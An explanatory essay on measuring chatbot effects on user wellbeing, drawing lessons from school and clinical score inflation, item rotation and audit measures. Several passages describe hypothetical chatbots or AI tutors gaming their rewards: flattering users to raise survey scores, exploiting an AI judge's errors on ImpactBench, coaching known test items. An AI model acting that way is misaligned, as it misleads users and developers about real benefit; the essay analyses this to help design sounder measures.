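Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 UK adults for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had received personal advice said they had followed it. In the control group, which the chatbot also gave some advice, 59.5% said they had followed it.

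The researchers combined ten measures, including the PHQ, GAD and WHO-5 questionnaires, into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. At follow-up the difference was 0.02, and the range of plausible values included zero. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropout is unlikely to have hidden a large difference.

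A company that rewarded mood at the end of a chat would conclude from these results that its chatbot should change the subject when users bring up their problems. Changing the subject would make no measurable difference to users' wellbeing two weeks later, but a user who needed help might not get any.

People who said they had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point question about whether it had made them feel better. The gap was the same in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who say they followed advice also tend to say it helped. A developer who rewarded answers to that question could be rewarding either a real benefit or a tendency to report one.

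Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how either kind of conversation compares with none. Each participant also had only one conversation, and the researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Giving the model personal information about users raised wellbeing at follow-up slightly, by 0.05 compared with impersonal advice, but not above the level of the hobby group.

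A longer trial studied the kind of warmth that companion apps sell. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken one trait, to vary how much the chatbot sought a relationship through humor, self-disclosure, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest. They randomly assigned participants to one of five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

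In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 0 to 100 scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired slightly of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others more. They rated the two kinds equally helpful throughout. A developer who compared the versions after one conversation, as is usual in training on human preferences, would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking ones a month later.

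The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points on average over the month, but this benefit also declined with repeated use. At the end, Kirk and colleagues measured emotional health with scales for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health with scales for loneliness and social connection. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05. The difference in social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which was not significant. These results are precise enough to rule out all but a very small effect of warmth over four weeks.

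But attachment kept growing. People using the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and it increased over the month even as they felt less understood. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot. About 23% of participants had come to like their chatbot less while becoming sadder at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern.

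The effects were largest at a moderate strength of about 0.5. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were steadily more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a strength of 0.28. They suggest that training on short-term approval could have caused this trend, but the trend alone doesn't prove it.

Both the warm and the cold groups used AI, so a zero difference between them doesn't mean AI had no effect on wellbeing. The study had a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to a chatbot only once, but people were not randomly assigned to that group or the main trial. Within the main trial, people assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those assigned to debate UK policy, although they had liked their conversations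 more at first. The trial's ten minutes a day is light use compared with how much some people use companions, and the effects on those heavier users could be larger in either direction.

### Recovery targets in England's talking therapy service

A longer questionnaire at a later date would avoid some of these problems but bring others, as England's National Health Service has already found. Since 2008 it has offered free therapy for depression and anxiety on a large scale, under a programme now called NHS Talking Therapies. Patients fill in the PHQ-9 and an anxiety scale, usually the GAD-7, at every session. A patient who starts with a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or 8 on the GAD-7 counts as a case, and a case who finishes below both cut-offs counts as *recovered*. For years the national target was a recovery rate of at least 50% among patients who completed treatment, which meant attending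 at least two sessions.

A cut-off creates the same incentive as a school pass mark. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 10 to 9 can count as recovered, while one whose score falls from 26 to 12 doesn't, despite improving far more. The service now also sets targets that require a *reliable change*, a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. This removes the reward for moving someone across the cut-off by a single point, but services still have a reason to prefer patients who are moderately unwell and likely to recover quickly.

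Measuring at every session also makes it possible to end treatment when the score happens to be low. Suppose a patient's depression stays at 12 on the PHQ-9, but weekly scores vary around that level with a standard deviation of 3. About one score in five will be below 10, and the chance of at least one such score in six sessions is about 74%. If treatment ends on that day, the patient is recorded as recovered on the depression scale, though neither the therapist nor the patient has misreported anything.

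Critics of the service, including some therapists who have worked in it, allege that this and worse happens. They describe pressure to discharge people when their scores dip, to go back over the forms with patients whose answers look too high, and to turn away people who are unlikely to recover. Their accounts make it credible that some services have gamed the target, but we can't tell from them how often.

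In 2018 the psychologist Michael Scott reported on 90 people who had been through the programme. He assessed them with diagnostic interviews and concluded that only 9.2% had fully recovered, far below the official rate of about half. But they were not a representative sample. Scott had met them as an expert witness in personal injury cases, and people seeking compensation for an injury may be slower to recover or more reluctant to report that they have recovered.

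David Clark, a psychologist who helped found the programme, has defended its use of the scales. Because patients fill them in at every session, the service has a final score for nearly all who complete treatment, including those who leave without warning. Before the programme, services that used scales only at the start and end lost track of many patients, who tended to have done worse than the rest. Clark and his colleagues also analysed public data and found better results in services with shorter waits, more sessions per patient and fewer missed appointments. This fits with the scores reflecting real recovery, although well-run services might also be better at managing their figures. Randomized trials had also supported the therapies before anyone set a target.

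The defence is strongest on dropout, which the Ash pilot handled much less well. It doesn't settle how much the target has inflated recovery rates, because services rarely interview patients independently after treatment. A therapy app could develop the same problem faster, because it can ask for a score at any moment, set when the course counts as finished, and try many ways of presenting the form. The Ash pilot avoided one of these risks by measuring everyone on fixed dates.

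### The case for rewarding long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues draw a different lesson from the advice trial, arguing that chatbots fail to improve people's lives partly because developers train them to please users in the next reply. They conclude that every company offering a general chatbot should provide at least one optional mode optimized for how users fare over days, weeks or longer.

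They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" is reasonable once. Repeating it for weeks may keep the user from facing the truth, but a reward that scores one reply at a time will never penalize the repetition.

They describe three kinds of training signal that could take longer-term effects into account, ordered here from cheapest to most expensive. The first scores individual replies for behavior that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Researchers would still have to check that this behavior leads to better outcomes. The second is the forecasting model mentioned earlier, which predicts how an unfinished conversation will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users say later, such as whether they regret a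 decision.

A chatbot rewarded for a predicted outcome can learn to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. Anderson and colleagues mention a technique called *potential-based shaping* that offers some protection. After each exchange, the chatbot gets a bonus equal to the change in the predicted outcome, and the prediction is set to zero when the conversation ends. Suppose the prediction starts at 0.4. If a flattering reply raises it to 0.7, the bonus is +0.3, followed by −0.7 at the end. If a franker reply raises it only to 0.5, the bonuses are +0.1 and −0.5. Both add up to −0.4. The bonuses give faster feedback during training, but no reply can increase their total, so the chatbot can increase its total reward only by improving the real outcome measured at follow-up.

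This protection disappears if the developer drops the follow-up and rewards the prediction alone. It also can't make up for a poor follow-up measure. Shaping helps training reach its target, as Anderson and colleagues say, but someone still has to choose the target.

One objection is that answers collected weeks later are too noisy to train on. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but argue that developers already optimize for engagement and immediate approval, which also affect users' lives, without anyone auditing those effects. This is a good argument against current practice but a weaker one for switching to long-term measures, because a poor long-term measure could also cause harm.

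Detecting an effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations would take about 12,600 answers for a single comparison between two versions, and more than 12 million for a thousand comparisons. A developer would have to look only for larger effects, run far fewer comparisons or use predicted answers, which is the easiest of these options to scale.

Privacy is a related objection, since following people for weeks could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues want follow-up to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. That would protect users but make nonresponse bias harder to correct, because correcting it requires knowing more about the people who don't answer.

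Others worry that a chatbot optimized for wellbeing would impose its developer's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot pushes back, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want those audited too.

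User choice is a good safeguard against a coach that nags, but it works less well against one that gradually changes what users want, because they can't overrule an influence they haven't noticed. Such changes can also raise life satisfaction scores, through response shift. Anderson and colleagues would reduce this risk by training the chatbot on several objectives, with explicit bounds on unjustified agreement and manipulation, rather than on the wellbeing score alone.

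### Surveys of users and tests of behavior

Two recent projects could supply such targets. One asked users about their lives, and the other tested how chatbots behave.

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that people's wellbeing was generally more closely related to how they approached AI than to how much they used the company's chatbot, Claude. The company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). The surveys measured life satisfaction, self-knowledge, relationships and how capable people felt.

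The clearest results concern intentionality, Anthropic's term for using AI deliberately and feeling in control of that use. People with higher intentionality did better on all four measures, with the strongest correlation, 0.36, for self-knowledge, according to a Chinese account of the study, 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Time spent, days active and number of conversations showed no clear relationship with wellbeing. Over the six months, only the measure of feeling capable fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12, with a drop of 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24.

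The survey is observational, so it can't show that deliberate use improves wellbeing. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to use anything deliberately. Respondents also rated their own intentionality and wellbeing, so a tendency to describe oneself favorably would raise both scores. Only 28% of the original group answered in September. There was also no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, so the fall in felt capability could have many causes. For example, some people may have started to judge themselves by a higher standard. The fall still deserves attention, because 80% of those interviewed about their skills said they had improved or gained some.

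Using the survey as a target would give a developer the wrong incentives. Claude could raise the intentionality score by asking users what they want from each conversation, so that they see their use as deliberate without changing it. It could raise felt capability by praising their work. A young programmer who hears every day that he is talented may report feeling more capable while he writes less and less code himself. The survey would then show an improvement in the area where it had found a problem.

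*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* tests chatbots in simulated conversations instead of surveying users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in a project led from the MIT Media Lab, collected 809 descriptions of good or bad chatbot behavior from 26 existing and new benchmarks. One good behavior is guiding a student towards their own solution. A program simulates conversations with users of different ages and backgrounds, and an AI judge decides whether the chatbot showed the behavior being tested. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten models, six for each combination of behavior and model.

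The models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of tests and avoided the undesirable behavior in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' learning and skills. This is consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which people's sense of their own capability fell, though neither study shows that poor support for learning caused the fall. The models did well on emotional support, but doing well in a simulated conversation doesn't guarantee that people will feel better later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month of emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than a month of policy debates. ImpactBench measures behavior that experts expect to help or harm people, and researchers still need to check whether it does.

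Developers have good reasons to want a high score on ImpactBench. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes results on a scale from red to green and an "AI Nutrition Label" meant for parents, teachers and policymakers. The lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* gives instructions for running and modifying the whole test. Outsiders can use these to check the results, but a developer can also run the test after every training step or use the judge's verdicts as a reward.

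A model trained this way would probably get better at some of the behaviors, which could be worth having. But the judge agreed with the majority of human experts in only 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so about one verdict in six was wrong by their standard, and the model would learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors. For example, a chatbot might learn to end every answer with a thoughtful question because the judge counts this as supporting independence, even when someone urgently needs a plain answer. The rankings also depend on how much weight each area gets, so a company could pick the weighting that suits its model.

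A chatbot that games ImpactBench has learned to perform well for simulated users and an AI judge, whereas training one to raise the scores in Anthropic's survey can reward it for changing how real people see themselves. Bad results from training on ImpactBench should also be easier to find, because researchers can read the conversations and compare them with the judge's verdicts. Training on the survey may distort the users' own answers, which would make them a less reliable check.

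Anthropic has announced $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The recipients will publish their evaluations as open-source projects that any developer can use, including for training.

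## New items, rotation and secrecy

A chatbot or tutor can exploit the details of a question only if that question, or a very similar one, comes up again. Testing programmes have long had the same problem when they reuse questions, because people who have taken a test tell others what was on it. The programmes respond by writing more questions, limiting how often each one appears and keeping them secret.

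### How testing programmes ration their items

A paper test can use a new form on each date. A computerized test that people can take on almost any day has to draw on an *item pool*, a stock of interchangeable items. Many of these tests are *adaptive*. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of the person's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. In a common model, the information from an item is

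I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the person's chance of answering correctly and a is how sharply the item separates people just above a level of ability from people just below it. When P is the same, an item with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1. A computer that always picks the most informative item will therefore use a few excellent items constantly and ignore much of the pool. As Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides explain in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2007), people can then prepare for the popular items, which become easier and make everyone look more able.

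One remedy is to choose items partly at random. In the "5-4-3-2-1" method, the computer picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the four most informative, and so on. From the fifth item onward, it picks the most informative item available.

The Sympson-Hetter method, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 1985, sets a ceiling r on the share of test-takers who see any one item. It separates the chance that the computer selects an item, P(S), from the chance that it then shows the item, k. The share of people who see the item is

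P(A) = k × P(S)

If the ceiling is 20% and one item is the best choice for half of all test-takers, its k must be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Each time the computer selects this item, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shows the item only if the number is 0.4 or less. Otherwise, it sets the item aside for the rest of that person's test and considers the next best one.

Blocking one item sends people to another. In this example, 30% of test-takers don't get the item that suits them best. If they all move on to an item that already suits another 15% best, the computer will select that item for 45% of people, and its k must fall to 0.44. That sends more people to a third item. Testing programmes therefore find the k values by simulating many tests, adjusting the values and simulating again. Van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive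 Testing*, showed why this can be slow and may not keep every item under the ceiling. Newer methods, such as the one that van der Linden and Choi refine in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, update the probabilities while real people take the test. Some programmes also "freeze" an overused item until its rate drops. Others rotate whole pools of items. *A Multiple Objective Test Assembly Approach for Exposure Control Problems* (2007) lists this among the alternatives to Sympson-Hetter, which was then the most common method in the industry.

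A ceiling also sets the minimum number of items a programme needs. If each test has L items and no more than a share r of test-takers may see any one item, the pool must contain at least L/r items. A 30-item test needs at least 150 items with a ceiling of 20%, and at least 3,000 with a ceiling of 1%.

### The memorized GRE

In 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, published *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*, which explained that continuous adaptive testing needed new ways to protect its large and expensive question pools. The following year, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent about 20 employees to take the new computerized GRE and remember what they could. Together they reconstructed 70% to 80% of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). ETS president Nancy Cole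 said, "We don't have an infinite supply of questions," and ETS halted the computerized test for the last week of December so that it could show each question to fewer people.

ETS had no evidence that anyone's results had been compromised, and Kaplan had a commercial interest in discrediting a test that made its large preparatory classes less profitable. ETS sued Kaplan, which paid $150,000 to settle in 1998 and promised not to memorize ETS questions again. But the judge found that some questions had reappeared often enough to make cheating possible, which supported Kaplan's main finding (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

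Limiting how often each item appears gives little protection against a team of memorizers unless the limit is very low. If each item appears on 20% of tests, the chance that at least one of 20 people sees a given item is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%. The chance falls to 64% with a limit of 5% and to 18% with a limit of 1%, but a 30-item test with a 1% limit needs a pool of 3,000 items.

The GRE had a more damaging leak in 2002, when Chinese- and Korean-language websites published its questions. ETS compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise in verbal scores only in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea, according to CBS News. ETS went back to paper tests there for the next two test dates.

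Testing programmes can look for the same pattern in single items. If the share of correct answers to one item jumps from 40% to 60% while the same people do no better on the others, the item has probably leaked. This check requires a record of how hard the item was before the leak. If an AI tutor has coached students on an item since it entered the pool, the item will look easy rather than leaked.

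AI training also gives a system far more practice with a pool than 20 employees could get. In a training run of 25,000 lessons, each followed by a ten-item test, each item in a pool of 3,000 would come up about 80 times on average. Even if the tutor never sees the questions, the rewards gradually reveal what is in the pool, because training makes lessons on one kind of problem more common if they keep earning high rewards.

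### AI-generated items and close copies

Language models have made new items much cheaper to write. Duolingo uses them to produce reading passages and questions for its English test, and people review the results. Researchers training AI tutors have let a model both write and check the question variants used to calculate rewards. Most of the remaining cost is in testing the items, because a programme normally has to try each new question, unscored, on hundreds of people to find out how hard it is.

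Cheap new items protect a test only if knowing the old ones doesn't help with them. Koretz and Béguin describe how ETS developed *item models*, templates for producing close variants that were supposed to be interchangeable. But in the GRE study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), close variants were generally easier than items in a different style. Changing only the names and numbers therefore offers little protection, because what people have learned about a question's style still helps them.

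A language model asked for "another question like this one" will tend to produce a close variant. A developer can instead ask for the same mathematics in words, as an equation, as a graph or as a picture. Even then, if a single model writes every item, the items will probably share patterns, such as answers that tend to be whole numbers, and a tutor trained on thousands of these tests could learn them.

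### Rotation in the ten-item example

The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much rotation can achieve. On a fixed form of ten items, one unit of effort raised the score by 1.0 through real improvement, 2.0 through coaching on four known items and 1.5 through a general response push. Now suppose that the ten items come at random from a pool of N. Each coached item appears on a given form with probability 10/N and adds 0.5 when it does, so coaching is worth

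4 × 0.5 × 10/N = 20/N

| Items in the pool | Coaching four items | General response push | Real improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Real improvement is worth more than coaching once the pool has more than 20 items. But from 14 items upwards the push is worth the most, and adding items never reduces its value. Rotation protects a score against tricks that work on particular items, but not against an influence on all the answers. It can even do harm if the push that replaces coaching leaves users worse off, as in the earlier flattery example.

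The formula also assumes that coaching one item doesn't help with any other. Suppose a pool has 200 items, but a program produced them from ten templates, and each form includes one item per template. If coaching carries over fully between variants, a tutor that coaches four templates gains 2.0 points, as much as it would on a fixed form. Real improvement gains more points than coaching only if less than about half of the coaching effect carries over. N should therefore count only the items that differ enough to need separate coaching, which may be far fewer than the pool contains.

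### Why equating needs repeated items

If the average score rises on a new form of a test, the pupils may know more or the questions may be easier. Testing programmes usually separate the two by *equating*, which puts scores from different forms on one scale. They repeat some *anchor* items from the old form on the new one and assume that any change in scores on those items comes from the pupils. Barlevy and Neal (2011) point out in *Pay for Percentile* that equating works better with more repeated items, but teachers can coach pupils on those items.

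Coaching pupils on the anchors can inflate the score for the whole test. Suppose a form has 40 items, ten of them anchors repeated from last year, when pupils got 60% of all items right. This year's pupils know no more, and the new items are no harder, but teachers have drilled the anchors. Pupils now get 70% of the anchors and 60% of the new items right, so the raw score rises only to 62.5%. The programme's statisticians see the better anchor results and conclude that the pupils have improved. Since pupils still got only 60% of the new items right, the statisticians also conclude that those items must be harder. Equating therefore raises the score to the equivalent of 70% on last year's form, the same as if teachers had coached every item.

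A programme can equate test forms without anchors by giving several forms at random to a large group of pupils and assuming that the groups taking each form are equally able. But teachers then know that some of those forms will return the following year, as Barlevy and Neal note. Barlevy and Neal also warn that outsiders can't easily check whether the equating was done properly, which makes it tempting to manipulate.

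The conflict matters less for training an AI tutor. The training method described earlier rewards a lesson for doing better than other lessons on the same problem. If all of those lessons end with the same test, a hard test lowers every score in the group but doesn't change which lessons score highest. The developer can therefore use completely new items every time, and needs equating only to find out whether this year's tutor teaches better than last year's.

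### Paying for rank

Barlevy and Neal proposed a similar solution for teachers, called *pay for percentile*. An education authority puts each pupil in a comparison set with pupils elsewhere who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. At the end of the year everyone takes the same test, and each pupil gets a percentile rank within the set. A teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of her pupils' ranks.

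A pupil's rank is the share of head-to-head contests the pupil won. If a teacher's three pupils score higher than 80%, 50% and 20% of the pupils in their sets, she has won half her contests. Only the order of the scores matters, so the authority doesn't have to put two tests on the same scale. It can use new items and a new format every year, which leaves teachers with little to coach.

In the simplest version of their model, where each pupil faces one opponent, the right prize for a win is

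prize = R / h(0)

R is the value to society of one unit of learning. The term h(0) is the rate at which extra learning raises the chance of winning when two pupils have had equally good teaching, so it depends on how much luck affects the result. With this prize, a teacher who adds a unit of learning earns R more on average. Barlevy and Neal prove that there is then an equilibrium in which every teacher puts in the efficient amount of effort and divides it efficiently between pupils.

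The proof assumes fair contests. Teachers who privately know how talented they are will put in less than the efficient effort, though Barlevy and Neal suggest that larger bonuses could offset this. The scheme doesn't prevent cheating, and it gives teachers no reason to encourage curiosity or anything else that the test leaves out. Some coaching also helps on tests with a new format, since a pupil who is good at guessing what an examiner wants has an advantage on any test.

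Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. If every teacher improves equally, or every teacher gets worse, the average rank stays at one half. Ranks don't record margins either, so a pupil who wins by one point counts as much as one who wins by thirty. Barlevy and Neal therefore want authorities to track progress with a separate test that has no consequences. Neal argues that authorities who use the same tests to motivate teachers and measure progress will keep failing at both.

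An AI company could therefore rank its tutor versions accurately while all of them got worse. A ranking based on a wellbeing scale would have a further problem, because the version that flattered its users most would rank highest whatever items the form contained.

### Trials in China and Tanzania

*Pay by Design* (Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial comparing pay for percentile with two simpler schemes in 216 rural primary schools in western China. Sixth-grade mathematics teachers in 52 schools received no incentive. Those in the other schools competed for bonuses of up to one or two months' salary. The researchers ranked teachers by their pupils' average end-of-year score in 54 schools and by their pupils' average gain in 56. They used pay for percentile in the remaining 54.

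After a year, pay for percentile had raised scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations compared with no incentive. The other two schemes had no significant effect on average scores. Pay for percentile did significantly better than paying for gains, but its lead of 0.06 over paying for average scores could be due to chance. Doubling the bonuses made no significant difference.

Teachers under pay for percentile seem to have taught more. Their pupils reported covering more of the curriculum, including more of its difficult parts, and scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on the hardest questions. In an earlier draft of the study, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015) also reported little evidence that any of the incentives increased test preparation.

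The results support basing bonuses on rank, but they don't show that new tests prevent coaching. Pupils in all the groups took the same exam, so the researchers couldn't compare a new format with a familiar one. They also measured learning with the exam that determined the bonuses, which is weaker evidence than a separate test would be.

*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) reports a trial in Tanzania that included such a test. The researchers assigned 60 schools to pay for percentile, 60 to a scheme that paid teachers for each skill a pupil mastered, and 60 to neither.

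| Effect after two years, in standard deviations | Test that determined bonuses | Test without consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for percentile | 0.13 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Pay for each skill mastered | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The simpler scheme did at least as well on both tests and cost less to run, so the Chinese result doesn't hold everywhere. The simpler scheme's design probably helped. Its several thresholds, and its higher payments for skills that fewer pupils mastered, gave teachers a reason to help both weak and strong pupils.

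In both groups, less than half of the gain appeared on the test without consequences. The two tests had similar content, so Mbiti and colleagues think pupils tried harder on the test that counted. If they are right, the extra gain came from greater effort across the whole test, and replacing every item would not have removed it.

### Few interchangeable items for wellbeing

Test writers can produce an almost unlimited number of algebra problems, but there are a limited number of ways to ask people whether they are satisfied with their lives. The SWLS always uses the same five statements, and its norms, translations and international comparisons all depend on that wording, so a developer who replaced the statements each month would lose most of what makes the scale useful. Single-question surveys are no easier to rotate, because switching between questions like the three that Meta's researchers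 compared would change the optimization target.

The way psychologists build these scales also limits what rotation can do. They choose items that the same people tend to agree with, because this makes a scale reliable. Whatever leads a user to agree with one item will therefore probably affect their answers to the others in the same way, including items the chatbot has never influenced directly. Items different enough to escape this influence may no longer measure the same construct.

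Item banks are a partial answer. The best known belong to PROMIS, a project funded by the US National Institutes of Health to measure symptoms and everyday functioning. Its depression bank has 28 statements, such as "I felt hopeless". Researchers used the answers of a large sample to place all 28 on one scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in a reference population. Two people can therefore answer different statements and still get comparable scores, and the norms still apply if one person answers different statements each month. Researchers have also linked the scale to the PHQ-9, so a clinic can convert scores between the two.

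If ten items are drawn at random from a bank of 28, coaching four of the 28 would be worth 20/28, or about 0.7 in the example, which is less than real improvement. The actual protection is weaker because the bank is public. Several of its statements are also close in meaning, such as those about feeling hopeless, helpless and worthless, so the number of different items is well below 28. The adaptive version doesn't draw at random either. It starts everybody at the same estimate, so without exposure limits everybody gets the same first item.

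Comparing scores from different statements also depends on measurement invariance. If a chatbot teaches its users to stop calling themselves worthless without making them less depressed, a user who gets a statement about worthlessness will look healthier than an equally depressed user who doesn't.

### Secrecy and random weighting

A testing programme can also publish a large pool and keep only the choice of items secret. In 2006 the economist Edward Lazear analysed when this is better than announcing what will be on the test. Suppose a test covers five of a course's 20 topics, and each tested topic that a pupil knows is worth 10 points. If the teacher announces the five topics, pupils learn those five as long as they value the effort of learning each one at less than 10 points. If the teacher keeps them secret, each of the 20 topics is worth 2.5 points on average. Pupils who value the effort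 at 2 points per topic then learn all 20, but pupils who value it at 4 points learn nothing, although they would have learned five if they had known which ones the test covered.

Secrecy works well for pupils who learn easily but can discourage those who struggle. An AI tutor in training doesn't get discouraged, because even a small average reward can shape its behavior. But when each topic rarely appears on the test, the rewards depend more on luck, so its developers need more lessons to find out which kind of teaching works.

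Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) studied incentive schemes that keep the weights secret, so that workers don't know how much each task counts toward their pay. In their model, an employer wants two tasks done, and a worker knows better than the employer which one is easier. If the worker knows the weights, he may neglect the harder task. If he doesn't, he can reduce his risk by working on both. Secrecy still makes his pay riskier, so the employer has to pay him more or accept less effort. Keeping the weights secret is most attractive when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker has only a slight preference between them.

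The argument depends on the worker's dislike of risk, but standard AI training maximizes average reward without regard to risk. Suppose a tutor can raise algebra scores by 11 points, or algebra and geometry scores by 5 points each. After the lesson, a coin toss decides whether algebra counts for 90% of the reward and geometry for 10%, or the reverse. Teaching only algebra earns 9.9 or 1.1, which averages 5.5. Teaching both always earns 5. Training will therefore favour algebra alone, as it would if each subject openly counted for half.

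Random weights start to favor teaching both topics if the developer rewards the square root of the result, which makes very uneven results less attractive. The average reward is then 2.10 for teaching only algebra and 2.24 for teaching both. But a developer could get a similar balance without secrecy by rewarding the lower of the two gains.

Secrecy and random weights can also be unfair. Kaplan began its experiment after clients said they had heard that lists of GRE questions were available, and such lists most benefit people with the right friends or enough money. Random weights can give two equally good teachers different bonuses by chance. Both objections matter for a school or clinic that is paid according to its results, but not much for a chatbot.

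A secret test is also harder for the public to check. The campaign group FairTest, a long-standing critic of ETS, complained in *ETS and Test Cheating* that nobody outside ETS had verified its claim to have enough item pools to defeat a team of memorizers. Patients and researchers could make the same complaint about a secret depression scale, with more reason, because they need to see the questions to judge what a score means. Many exam boards compromise by publishing questions after use. This lets outsiders examine the test, but it also gives test-preparation companies, and anyone training an AI tutor, past questions to search for patterns.

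## Checking with measures the system is not rewarded for

Researchers mostly discovered inflated school scores by giving pupils a second test that carried no rewards. But a second test is expensive, and pupils may not try hard on it. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting a few unfamiliar questions inside the main test, and called the result a *self-monitoring assessment*. AI developers can likewise keep an *audit measure*, which measures the same construct but which the system gets no reward for raising, and check whether it rises along with the rewarded score.

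### Audit items inside a test

*Content audit items* cover parts of the subject that the ordinary items leave out. *Style audit items* test the same material in an unfamiliar form. For example, a style audit item on the Pythagorean theorem could let pupils use a calculator and give them a triangle whose sides aren't whole numbers, so memorizing 3:4:5 wouldn't help.

Test writers can find such patterns by comparing several years of test forms and reading test-preparation books. This makes repetition easy to see, but omissions are harder to spot because the writers have to keep the whole subject in mind.

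They also have to agree on what the score should represent. After the No Child Left Behind Act, an official panel considered how to use the national assessment, NAEP, to check state tests. It concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, since the two could differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the state's test with the mathematics it is meant to measure. If pupils can solve a problem in only one format, anyone who takes their scores to mean general skill will overestimate them. The panel's rule is also far too lenient, since it would have confirmed even New York's heavily inflated gains.

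Koretz and Béguin describe five designs, which differ mainly in when the audit items enter the test.

| When audit items enter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the first year, with the same items every year | The first year gives a baseline from before any coaching | Writers must guess what teachers will exploit, and the items become familiar |
| In the first year, with several sets that take turns | Teachers find the items harder to predict | Writers need several sets at once, each with its own style |
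| After two or more years | Writers can target the shortcuts teachers actually use | There is no baseline |
| Some in the first year and more later | The test has a baseline and targeted items | The items take up more of the test, and the early ones must still be free of coaching |
| Later, with pupils elsewhere answering both kinds of item | Pupils whom nobody coached for this test supply the baseline | It is expensive, and those pupils may follow another curriculum or make little effort |

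With a baseline, the estimate is simple:

inflation ≈ rise on ordinary items − rise on audit items

If pupils go from 60% to 72% on the ordinary items and from 50% to 54% on the audit items, about 8 of the 12 points look like inflation. Percentages are a rough scale, though, because a gain near 100% is harder to make than one near 50%. Koretz and Béguin use a standard model of test answers instead:

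P(correct) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the pupil's proficiency, β is the item's difficulty, α is how sharply the item separates strong pupils from weak ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. If pupils have learned more mathematics, θ rises and the difficulties stay the same. If teachers have coached the ordinary items, those items become easier relative to the audit items. Researchers can test for coaching by checking whether the model fits better when they allow the difficulties of the repeated ordinary items to change.

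Without a baseline, a gap could mean that the audit items were harder all along. Researchers can still check whether the gap is larger where coaching is more likely. Koretz and Barron made a similar comparison in Kentucky, using new and reused questions. In three of four mathematics comparisons, the new questions were modestly harder relative to the reused ones in schools whose scores had risen most. They found no such pattern in reading. Researchers can use this approach to find where score inflation is worse, but not to measure its total size.

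### Three pilots in New York

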